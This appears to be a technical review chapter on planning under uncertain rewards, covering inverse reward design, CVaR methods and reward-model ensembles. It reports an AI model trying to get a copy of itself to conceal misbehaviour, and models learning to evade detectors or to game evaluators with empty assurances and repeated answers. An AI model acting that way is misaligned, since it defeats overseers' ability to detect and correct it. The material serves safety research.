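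Training against a cheating detector also means that the detector can no longer serve as an independent measure. METR warns that if future models show far fewer bad tendencies, they may only have learned to avoid detection, and OpenAI reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A team that trains against one detector should keep a second, built differently, for the harm axis of the plot. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the team should hold both constant while λ varies.

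## Planning against several possible reward functions

The Exploit policy looked safe to a risk-averse agent because the only reward function used to score its runs left out the harm. Suppose the designers had a second candidate reward function that also subtracts 1 point for each unit of harm. Exploit would return 8 under the proxy and −12 under the second candidate, while Honest would average 8.5 under both. An agent that judges each policy by its worst score across the candidates picks Honest.

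Finding a second candidate reward is difficult because designers who had thought of the harm would probably have penalized it in the original reward. The methods below therefore derive candidates from information designers already have, such as the reward they wrote, the environment they wrote it for, or a few demonstrations of the task.

### Reading a reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward that designers write as evidence about the reward they want. Designers usually choose a reward that makes the robot behave well in a particular training environment. The written reward is therefore good evidence about what they want in that environment, but poor evidence about what they want when the robot meets something missing from it.

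The method describes a run $\xi$ by its features $\phi(\xi)$, which are measurable quantities such as minutes spent or squares of grass crossed. A list of weights $w$ gives the points for each unit of each feature, and the return is the weighted sum $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. If the true weights are $w^*$, the probability that the designers write the proxy weights $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\left(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right),$$

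where $\tilde M$ is the training environment and $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count when the robot optimises $\tilde w$ there. A larger β means more skilful designers. From this assumption the method proceeds in five steps:

1. Optimise the written reward in the training environment and record the feature counts.
2. For each candidate $w$, work out how well that behaviour scores under $w$, compared with the behaviour that other possible proxies would have produced.
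3. Combine this with a prior, the probability given to each candidate beforehand, to get a posterior, the probability after seeing the written reward.
4. Draw a sample of candidates from the posterior.
5. In the new environment, choose the plan whose lowest score across the sample is highest.

A small example shows how the designers' choice of proxy affects the posterior. In the delivery robot's training town, crossing the park takes 4 minutes, 3 of them on grass, and going round it takes 6 minutes. The robot loses 1 point per minute. The true penalty for each minute on grass is either 0 or 2 points, with equal prior probability. The designers could write a proxy that leads the robot through the park or one that leads it round, and they write the second.

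If the true penalty is 2, the park scores −10 and the detour −6, so with β = 1 the designers would choose this proxy with probability 0.98. If the true penalty is 0, the park scores −4 and the probability is 0.12. The posterior probability of the 2-point penalty is therefore 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or about 89 per cent.

Suppose the next town has a blue surface that the designers never considered. Neither training route crosses it, so its weight doesn't appear in any of these sums, and the posterior over that weight is the same as the prior. This holds for any feature absent from training, as long as the prior doesn't tie its weight to the others. The robot therefore stays unsure about the blue surface even after it becomes fairly sure about grass.

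The comparison in step 2 takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a planning problem for every proxy the designers might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One samples a limited number of proxies. The other is based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. This method treats the robot's behaviour in training as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

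The robot becomes cautious only at step 5. The posterior alone isn't enough, because averaging the return over all the candidate reward functions gives the same plan as using the average weights. If the blue surface has an average weight of zero, the robot treats it like ordinary pavement.

Inverse reward design also works only if the designers were roughly right about the environment they tested. Suppose the training town included the courtyard and the lift bridge, and the written reward sent the robot through the courtyard. Under the true 40-point penalty for collisions, the courtyard averages 0 and the bridge 11.8. Under the model with β = 1, designers who wanted that penalty would write such a reward about once in 130,000 times. The method would therefore almost rule out the true reward, because it would treat an oversight as a deliberate choice. A smaller β reduces this problem, but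 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and leave systematic mistakes to later work.

### Lavaland

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid of squares with four types of terrain: dirt, grass, targets and lava. Apart from the targets, the training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava. The test map is 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. The true reward penalises lava, but the proxy doesn't account for it because the designer wrote the proxy for a map without any. The researchers measured harm directly, as the share of test runs in which the robot entered a lava square.

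In the simplest version, the robot has a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. In a second version, which imitates reward hacking, two sensors agree about the terrain throughout training, but at test time lava looks like a target to one and like grass to the other. In both versions, the robot was more likely to enter lava when it planned with the proxy alone than when it used inverse reward design with worst-case planning. In the second version, the cautious robot went to targets that both sensors recognised.

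Two harder versions replace the terrain labels with 50 noisy measurements per square, whose distribution depends on the terrain. In the first, the designer fits a linear reward to the raw measurements, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and targets. The method still kept the robot out of lava, with results much like those with labels. In the second, the designer first trains a classifier to sort squares into the three known types, then attaches a reward to its output. Every approach, including inverse reward design, did worse in this version.

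The classifier must put lava into one of the three familiar categories. If a map has several lava squares, there is a good chance that it labels at least one of them a target. That label discards most of the evidence that the square is unusual, so the posterior is unlikely to be wide there. The same could happen to a delivery robot whose vision system reports every surface as road, pavement or grass.

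These experiments have two limitations. Lava is the only unfamiliar terrain and it is always bad, so a robot that never left its starting square would get a perfect score. The main comparison also doesn't include a robot that used the posterior with ordinary averaging, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the posterior and how much from risk aversion.

### Which zero the scores start from

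Worst-case planning has another complication that averaging does not. Suppose the delivery robot can take a short route that crosses two squares of the blue surface or a long route that avoids it. The short route scores 6 + 2w, where w is the weight of the blue surface, and the long route scores 2. The posterior gives equal probability to w = +2, 0 and −3. The last two columns of the table show each route's score relative to the other's.

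| Weight w | Short route | Long route | Short minus long | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 10 | 2 | 8 | −8 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | −4 |
| −3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Mean | 5.33 | 2 | 3.33 | −3.33 |
| Worst | 0 | 2 | −2 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the mean reward takes the short route, while one that maximises the worst-case reward takes the long route, because the worst case is 2 on the long route and 0 on the short one.

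If both routes are scored relative to the long one, the long route scores 0 under every candidate and the short route's worst score is −2, so the robot still takes the long route. If they are scored relative to the short route instead, the short route scores 0 and the long route's worst score is −8, so the robot takes the short route, even though the candidates, their probabilities and the routes haven't changed.

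This can't happen with averages, because subtracting the reference lowers every route's mean by the same amount. The worst case is different because the amount subtracted depends on the candidate. A route that serves as its own reference scores zero under every candidate, so it wins unless some other route is better under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting all the features by a constant in training leaves the posterior unchanged, so more data of the same kind won't settle which reference is right.

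They considered three reference points:

- **The starting state.** Staying put scores zero under every candidate, so a robot that is very unsure will tend not to move.
- **The training behaviour.** The average feature counts from training score zero, so a robot that is very unsure tries to reproduce what it did in training.
- **The other available runs.** Each candidate's scores are adjusted for how much reward that candidate makes available overall, so the robot looks for a run that compares well with the alternatives under all of them.

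In a preliminary comparison, the training behaviour worked best as the reference. The researchers think this is because the test maps were similar enough to the training map that a similar run was usually possible, and they expect the best choice to vary between settings. A team that mainly wants to avoid harm should choose a reference that is acceptable under every plausible reward. A parcel robot could probably use waiting at the depot, but a car on a motorway could not use stopping suddenly.

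In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead define a policy's loss as how far it falls short of the best policy under the same candidate reward, and they choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. The losses are 0, 0 and 2 for the short route and 8, 4 and 0 for the long route, so this rule picks the short route. It would avoid the blue surface only if the worst candidate weight were below −6. The rule treats a missed benefit of 8 points as seriously as 8 points of damage, which is reasonable if the goal is efficiency but probably wrong if the goal is to avoid harm.

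Designers also have to decide whether to take the minimum over the candidate reward functions once for the whole run or separately at every step. Suppose a route crosses one square each of two unfamiliar surfaces, and the sample contains two candidates. One gives the surfaces weights of −3 and +2, and the other gives them +2 and −3. Each candidate totals −1 over the whole run, so the minimum is −1. If the minimum is taken at every step, it is −3 on each square, or −6 in total.

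The step-by-step version is more pessimistic because it can combine bad weights from different candidates. It was still much more reliable in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because the robot works from a limited sample of candidates. If each of five unfamiliar surfaces independently has a one-in-three chance of getting a bad weight, only one candidate in 243, on average, gives bad weights to all five. For each surface, the step-by-step version needs only one candidate that gives it a bad weight.

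### Weighing the worst candidates by their probability

Worst-case planning ignores how likely each candidate is. Even if w = −3 had a probability of only 1 per cent, the short route's worst score would still be 0 and the robot would still take the long route.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replace the worst case with CVaR across the posterior. Their method, known as BROIL, maximises

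$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_R[\psi(\pi,R)]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)],$$

where $R$ ranges over the candidate reward functions and $\psi(\pi,R)$ is the expected return of the policy under $R$. The formula uses λ and α as before. Brown and colleagues define both the other way round, so a setting that they write as λ = 0.2, α = 0.95 means λ = 0.8, α = 0.05 here.

With α = 0.1 and a 1 per cent chance that w = −3, the CVaR of the short route is (0.01 × 0 + 0.09 × 6) / 0.1 = 5.4, and the robot takes the short route at every λ. With the original equal probabilities and α = 1/3, the CVaR is 0, and the robot switches to the long route once λ exceeds 0.625. The method therefore responds to the probability of the bad candidate, but it can let the robot risk a disaster whose posterior probability is low enough.

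BROIL averages over chance events and applies the risk measure only across candidate reward functions. The method of Benyamine and colleagues works the same way, but its candidates are models of the world.

The score $\psi$ can also be the policy's return minus a demonstrator's return under the same candidate. Brown and colleagues call this baseline regret, which makes the demonstrator the reference point. One of their experiments shows how much the choice of reference point matters. On a small grid of red and white squares, a person demonstrates a path to the exit that stays on white. The demonstration suggests that red is worse than white but not by how much, and it doesn't cover a corner from which the quickest way out crosses red. The researchers drew 2,000 candidate rewards from the posterior and set α to the worst 5 per cent.

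The policy for the average reward took the shortcut through red. With full weight on CVaR, the version that used regret avoided red, but the version that used total return still took a shortcut through a red square, because some candidate reward functions also penalized white squares and a long detour on white scored badly under those. Full risk aversion therefore kept the agent off the suspicious squares only when it was combined with a comparison to a demonstrator who avoided them. Brown and colleagues evaluated the policies across the posterior without fixing a true reward, so the experiment doesn't establish which of the two versions was better.

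BROIL finds its policy with linear programming, which is fast but requires a limited set of states and a known model of the environment. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) adapted it to ordinary reinforcement learning as PG-BROIL, in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. In each training round, the algorithm runs the current policy and scores the same runs under every candidate reward. It then gives the candidates under which the policy does worst extra influence on the next update. In the notation used here, a candidate in the worst fraction α has its probability multiplied by (1 − λ) + λ/α, and any other candidate by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the multipliers are 5.5 and 0.5. The method takes more computation than usual but no extra runs.

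In one test, a simulated two-joint arm learned to reach a target from five comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. No demonstration entered one region of the tabletop, so the posterior weight for that region ranged from −1 to +1. The researchers then moved the target so that the region was sometimes in the way. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 200, that the arm spent in each place.

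| Method | What training maximised | Unseen region | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBRL | The single most likely reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX | The average reward | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| RAIL | A risk-averse score over outcomes, with one learned reward | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| PG-BROIL | Mostly CVaR over rewards (λ = 0.85, α = 0.1) | 1.7 | 102.0 |

Bayesian REX is the most useful comparison because PG-BROIL starts from the same posterior. The average weight of the unseen region happened to be positive, so an arm trained on the average reward often entered it, while PG-BROIL mostly stayed out. RAIL also stayed out but hardly reached the target. It differs from PG-BROIL in how it learns from demonstrations and in its kind of caution, so its poor result isn't a clean test of risk aversion over outcomes. Results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 35 steps for Bayesian REX in the unseen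 region), and the experiment used only three training seeds.

A second test came closer to reward hacking. Three comparisons were meant to teach a robot to collect litter and keep off a grey border. In the demonstrations that people preferred, the robot also spent more time on white floor, and the average reward valued white floor about as highly as litter. A robot trained on the average reward collected 1.6 pieces of litter per episode. Many individual candidate reward functions penalised white floor, so a robot trained with PG-BROIL could not rely on standing there for reward, and it collected 8.4 pieces. However, Javed and colleagues reported the value of λ that gave the best results, and a team without access to the true reward could not choose λ in the same way.

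They also found that training could become unstable when almost all the weight was on CVaR. In a navigation task, the policy trained at λ = 1 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.8, so the algorithm missed the best policy at λ = 1, as can also happen with risk aversion over outcomes.

### How good the posterior has to be

More recent work tests what happens when the posterior is inaccurate. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) introduced QVIRL, a faster way to estimate a posterior over rewards from demonstrations. They compared it with ValueWalk, a slow but accurate sampling method, and AVRIL, an earlier fast method. In each of 100 random gridworlds, they gave the methods five short demonstrations, which covered at most 25 of the 64 squares. They then found one policy for the average reward and another that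 maximised CVaR over the worst 10 per cent of candidates. In the table, true return is 0 for random behaviour and 100 for the best possible policy.

| Posterior | True reward inside the 90% interval | True return, mean policy | True return, CVaR policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% of squares | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 90% of squares | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | 52% of squares | −22.2 | 36.7 |

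With an accurate posterior, risk aversion made almost no difference to the average true return. With QVIRL, risk aversion may have lowered the return slightly, although the standard errors are about 2 points. With AVRIL, whose posterior was far too confident, risk aversion raised the return by 59 points, but only to about half of what the better posteriors achieved without risk aversion. A team with limited time would probably gain more by improving its posterior than by adjusting its risk aversion.

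These results are averages over many worlds, and risk aversion is meant to help in the bad ones. The methods could also always represent the true reward, which is a favourable condition. QVIRL can learn from raw images, and Bajgar and colleagues used it on the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, but they compared cautious and ordinary policies only in the gridworlds. They warn that QVIRL trains its posterior only where it has data, and they recommend adding runs from outside the demonstrations because the demonstrations omit the places where uncertainty matters most.

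### What the candidates have to contain

Planning against several rewards helps only if at least one plausible candidate gives the harm roughly its proper weight. If the most pessimistic weight for the blue surface had been −1 instead of −3, the short route's worst score would have been 4, and even the most cautious robot would have crossed it. Similarly, Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee bounds the true loss only if the true reward is one of the candidates.

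Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which adding candidate reward functions of the same form would not help. If Lavaland described each square by its red, green and blue colour values, a weighted sum of the three probably could not express a preference for targets over dirt, dirt over grass and anything over lava. In that case, no weights would come close to the true reward, however wide the prior over them.

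The harm also has to affect the features. If the delivery robot records only minutes and deliveries, an eight-minute trip with a collision has the same features as one without, so every candidate reward function gives them the same score. A new hazard must also produce unusual feature values, which a classifier with a fixed set of categories may prevent.

A team can check these conditions before it trains a policy:

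1. Collect examples of harmful runs, real or staged, and pair each one with an acceptable alternative. Score both under every candidate. If no candidate prefers the alternative, worst-case planning over whole runs has no reason to avoid the harm. With CVaR, the candidates that do prefer it also need enough probability to matter at the chosen α.
2. Leave a known hazard out of the training environment, as Lavaland does, and put it into the test environment. The candidates' scores should spread out where the hazard is. If they agree there, the features are hiding it.
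3. Plan with at least two reference points. If the policy changes, someone has to decide which comparison is appropriate.

It is also worth leaving out something harmless or useful in the same way, to find out how much the robot's caution costs.

### Asking about unfamiliar things

The usual objection to worst-case planning is that it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. In Bajgar and colleagues' gridworlds, the policy that was best under the true reward scored −4.1 on CVaR under the accurate posterior because it crossed squares that the demonstrations didn't cover, so a cautious planner would have rejected it.

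The robot can ask about its reward before acting. In the route example, a robot that learned w before setting out would take the short route when w is +2 or 0 and the long route when it is −3, for an average return of (10 + 6 + 2) / 3 = 6. Without asking, the cautious robot gets 2 and the risk-neutral robot averages 5.33. Asking therefore raises the average return by 4 points for the cautious robot but only 0.67 for the risk-neutral one, so being able to ask matters much more for a system that is risk-averse about its reward. Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case loss could help the team decide when the robot should ask. If even the best policy has a worst-case loss above what the team will tolerate, the robot needs more feedback before it acts.

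*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions to a person with cautious planning. The robot stores the environments it meets in batches. For each batch, the algorithm poses a question in the form of a small set of candidate reward functions, choosing the set whose answer should reduce uncertainty most. For each environment in the batch, the person picks the candidate that produces the best behaviour there. The algorithm updates the posterior after every answer and carries it over to the next batch. Meanwhile, the robot plans cautiously, using either the worst of several sampled rewards or the average reward minus a penalty for variance.

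In 12 × 12 gridworlds, an earlier method in which the robot asked all its questions about a single environment came close to the best possible return after about 50 questions, but never identified the reward completely. The batch method identified it completely after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches, or after about 40 when each new batch introduced features the robot had never seen. Asking about different environments helped because two rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment often produce different behaviour in another.

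The cautious planners often kept the robot near its starting square while the posterior was wide, a failure known as blindness to success. Of the settings Liampas tried, a mild variance penalty gave the best balance of return and certainty. But he warns that a strong penalty could lead a robot to choose a harmful action simply because its reward is certain.

This can happen even with a mild penalty. Suppose every candidate scores a harmful action at −5, while two equally likely candidates score the intended action at 0 and 10. The intended action has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so a variance penalty with a coefficient of 1 gives it a score of −20, and the robot chooses the harmful action. Worst-case planning and CVaR avoid this mistake because the intended action is better under both candidates. They are safer than a variance penalty for avoiding harm, even though the variance penalty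 did better in these tests.

Liampas also used a program instead of human participants. The program knew the true reward and answered with some randomness. People would have to judge behaviour without knowing the true reward, and a person who overlooked a hazard when writing the reward might overlook it again when answering.

Two papers try to direct people's attention to features that their demonstrations left unclear. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot looks for these features by comparing how much each one varies in the demonstrations with how much it varies under simulated policies that either optimise it or ignore it. If a person seems to ignore a feature, they may not care about it, or the demonstrations may have failed to show that they do. The robot then names the feature, for example by saying that it is unsure how to handle the distance to a laptop. *Asking Smarter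 Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to correct the posterior and to point out the unclear features when people compare two behaviours.

Both methods start from a list of candidate features. According to *Asking Smarter Questions*, engineers can write this list by hand, learn it from data or extract it from a language model. A robot can't ask about a feature that isn't on the list. Such a list is hard to write for the free-form output of a language model, so developers often train several neural reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

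## Penalising disagreement between learned reward models

A reward model learned from people's choices gives each of a language model's answers a single score, with no measure of how reliable that score is. Developers can train several such models and lower the scores of answers on which they disagree. This applies pessimism to the reward, using trained networks instead of a posterior over hand-written rewards. It reduces harm only if the models disagree on the answers they score wrongly.

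### Learning a reward from comparisons

To collect the data, developers show people a prompt and two responses and ask which response is better. A neural network then learns a score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

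A response that scores 1 point more than its rival should win 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points more should win 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

This formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the fit unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this is a problem when a team combines several models, because each model's scores may be shifted by a different constant. Suppose one model scores response A at 2 and response B at 3, while another scores A at 2 and B at 1. The lower of the two scores is 2 for A and 1 for B, so a cautious team picks A. If the second model's scores are both 10 points higher, the lower scores become 2 for A and 3 for B, and the team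 picks B. The disagreement between the models also changes, from 0 to 10 points on A and from 2 to 8 points on B.

Eisenstein and colleagues deal with the arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores by adding a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. A team that only averages its models doesn't need this term, because a constant added to one model's scores shifts the average of every response equally. Worst-case planning has a similar problem with its reference point.

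### Two ways to get a spread

Researchers commonly build a reward-model ensemble by training several models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five copies of a language model from scratch, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. These were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they picked the more helpful response 69.2 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

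Two models built on different copies still disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. Models built on the same copy agreed more, but some of this agreement was misplaced. The response one model scored highest also got good scores from others built on the same copy, but much lower scores from models built on other copies. An ensemble that varies only the last stage of training takes little compute, but its members' scores differ too little.

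The alternative is a single *distributional* reward model that outputs a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, built two versions. One outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, so the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

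where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people's choices between two responses are close to random, the model can explain this with similar means or with a large spread. The other version is categorical. It assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels, so it can represent a response that some people like and others hate.

Models in an ensemble disagree because of randomness in training and the limits of the data, whereas the spread in a distributional model comes mostly from people judging by different standards and would remain even with unlimited data.

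### One formula for three rules

Before the team can train against several reward models, it has to combine their scores for each response into one number. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried the mean of the scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They found that the two cautious rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, reduced reward hacking. Choosing between the rules and setting the multiple still took largely trial and error.

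*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives all three from the entropic risk measure, applied to the possible scores of a single response instead of the returns of different runs. Here $p$ is the reward model's probability distribution over those scores, and the adversary pays β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence to replace it with a worse distribution $Q$:

$$\tilde r=\min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\}=-\beta\log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

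The β here is the reciprocal of the one used for the delivery robot, so a smaller β now means more caution. The score approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. If the distribution is Gaussian, the score is exactly

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

which is the third rule, with the multiple set at $1/(2\beta)$.

When β = 1, a response A with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 5 − 0.25/2 = 4.875. Response B has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The adversary minimises B's score by moving its mean from 6 to 2, which adds a penalty of 2, so B scores 2 + 2 = 4. A scores higher, although B has the higher mean. B would score higher if β were above 1.875.

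Now suppose every model overrates a bad response B in the same way, so the standard deviation of its scores is only 0.2. B scores 6 − 0.04/2 = 5.98 and beats A. Lowering β for more caution doesn't help, because A has the larger spread and loses more points. The adversary can lower B's score without a large penalty only if the models already give low scores some probability.

Uncertainty does not by itself require a penalty either. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* also derives a formula with the opposite sign, $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, by treating the reward as evidence about which responses are best and averaging over its possible values. This formula would give B a score of 8. The minus sign comes from choosing to guard against a wrong reward model.

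The Gaussian version can fail badly when an ensemble's scores form two clusters. For example, if eight of ten models score a response at 6 and two score it at 0, the mean is 4.8 and the minimum is 0.

| β | Entropic formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.09 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −1.60 |

The last score is lower than any score the ten models gave. The paper still recommends the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles, because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score and tends to be too high with few models. But with five models, the relative error in the variance alone is about 71 per cent, so small differences in spread are unreliable.

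RLHF already has a coefficient, also written β, that sets the penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The paper uses the same value for both purposes, which removes one setting to tune, but acknowledges that the purposes differ. With a light reference penalty of β = 0.05, a response with a standard deviation of 0.5 would lose 2.5 points. That makes sense only if the spread is calibrated, meaning it matches the size of the models' actual errors. Ordinary comparison data makes calibration harder, because someone who is 51 per cent sure and someone who is 99 per cent sure give the same label.

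### When labellers have conflicting aims

Penalising the spread has a good chance of working if some of the labels reflect the harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with a public data set of conversations between people and an AI assistant. In half of the comparisons, people chose the more helpful response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The reward model's input did not include which question the labeller had answered, a situation the researchers call hidden context.

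They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a model that should refuse. Each prompt had one safe response and one harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often a reward model agreed with people about ordinary requests. The cautious versions scored each response by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution.

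| Reward model | Labels used | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

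Caution cut the categorical model's jailbreak rate from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent with no loss of helpfulness accuracy. Part of that drop only offset a worse starting point, since the standard model's rate was 25.1 per cent. The cautious model's jailbreak rate was roughly half the standard model's, and its accuracy was 2 points lower.

The method worked because one set of labels favoured harmful but useful answers and the other did not, so the reward distribution for such answers was wide and extended to low values. In the terms used for hand-written rewards, one of the candidates already gave the harm its proper weight. If all the labellers had judged only helpfulness, they would have had no reason to disagree about these answers, and the distribution would not have extended so low.

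The jailbreak rate also measures only how the reward models rank pairs of responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues expect an assistant trained on a reward model to produce the responses that the model scores higher, but they didn't train an assistant. Training would search through many more responses than the two in each pair, including some that might exploit the cautious score.

A team that records which question each labeller answered can more simply train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and choose how to combine them. The distributional method is more useful when the team doesn't know that labellers read their instructions differently. The team can detect this by measuring how much of the variation in scores is explained by differences between responses. With the mean-and-variance version, that share was 89 per cent for the helpful labels and 77 per cent for the harmless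 ones, but only 53 per cent when the researchers mixed the two. A low share is a reason to look at the responses with the widest spread of scores and ask what people disagreed about.

Averaging can also hide a minority's concerns. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks responses by how often they win, regardless of how much is at stake. In their example, an assistant for college applicants asks users whether they want information about a grant for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so the learned reward scores the information lower, although a few users need it badly. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The width of a learned distribution therefore depends partly on the assumptions built into the model and is only a rough guide to how much anyone would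 be harmed.

### Errors that every model shares

Mistakes are harder for an ensemble of reward models to detect when all its members learn them from the same labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did better than single models, but some kinds of reward hacking still occurred with every ensemble. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did best. Taking the minimum of the members' scores was generally worse than using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

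A model trained to write factually consistent summaries made them too short, and one trained on people's ratings of summary quality made them too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every reward model shown gave a positive score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Penalising disagreement can do little about a reply like that. It worked better in another example, where only one reward model gave an off-topic reply a good score.

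Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show algebraically why the spread misses shared errors. Suppose there are $J$ models, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error})=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

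Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean, and the formula assumes that no model scores systematically higher or lower than the others on a given prompt. The disagreement and the variance of the mean's error add up to $\sigma^2$. With five models, $\sigma^2=1$ and uncorrelated errors, the disagreement is 0.8 and the variance is 0.2. If the correlation is 0.75, the disagreement is 0.2 and the variance is 0.8. So for models of a given accuracy, an ensemble that agrees more has a less reliable average.

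Adding models helps little when their errors are correlated. At a correlation of ρ = 0.75, five models are equivalent to 1.25 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.33. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

They also prove that the models' scores alone can't be used to detect a shared error. If every model overrates a response by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the response were 2 points better. Any statistic computed from those scores, including the spread, is therefore the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires an outside measure of quality or some extra assumption.

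A shared error also does more damage when there are more responses to choose from. *Best-of-N* selection samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, which favours responses whose scores are too high. If $v$ is the variance of the mean's error and the errors have no heavy tails, the selected response's score is too high by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln N}$ on average, ignoring any error common to all responses to the prompt. With $v=0.8$, this limit is 2.4 points for 32 candidates and 3.2 points for 512.

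In another test, Afrin and Shihab compared several rules for combining the scores of five judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school-level maths problems from the GSM8K collection, and each rule picked one answer per problem. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 10.0 per cent of the problems. The minimum and an uncertainty penalty each did so for 10.8 per cent, a difference of one problem, and the best single judge did so for 7.5 per cent. The language model was weak, and only 41 per cent of problems had any correct answer to pick, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from the choice of rule, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

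A longer experiment shows more clearly how shared errors develop. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K without using the answers. They asked an evaluator model whether each solution was correct and used the log-probability that it answered yes as the reward. When the model evaluated its own work, accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90, almost as high as with training on the true answers. With further training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and to repeat its final answer over and over.

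They repeated the training with four evaluators: the model itself and frozen copies of three models from other developers. The reward curve was smoother, but accuracy collapsed again late in training because the model found templates that most of the evaluators accepted. The evaluators were different models from different developers, so the failure can't be explained by an ensemble whose members differed only in their random seeds.

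The reward was the average of the four evaluators' log-probabilities, with no separate penalty for disagreement, but averaging log-probabilities is already fairly cautious. If three evaluators give a solution a 99 per cent chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1 per cent, the average log-probability is equivalent to a 31 per cent chance, compared with about 75 per cent for an ordinary average. One evaluator's confident rejection would therefore have greatly reduced the model's reward. A stronger penalty might have delayed the collapse, but it would have had little effect once the evaluators agreed.

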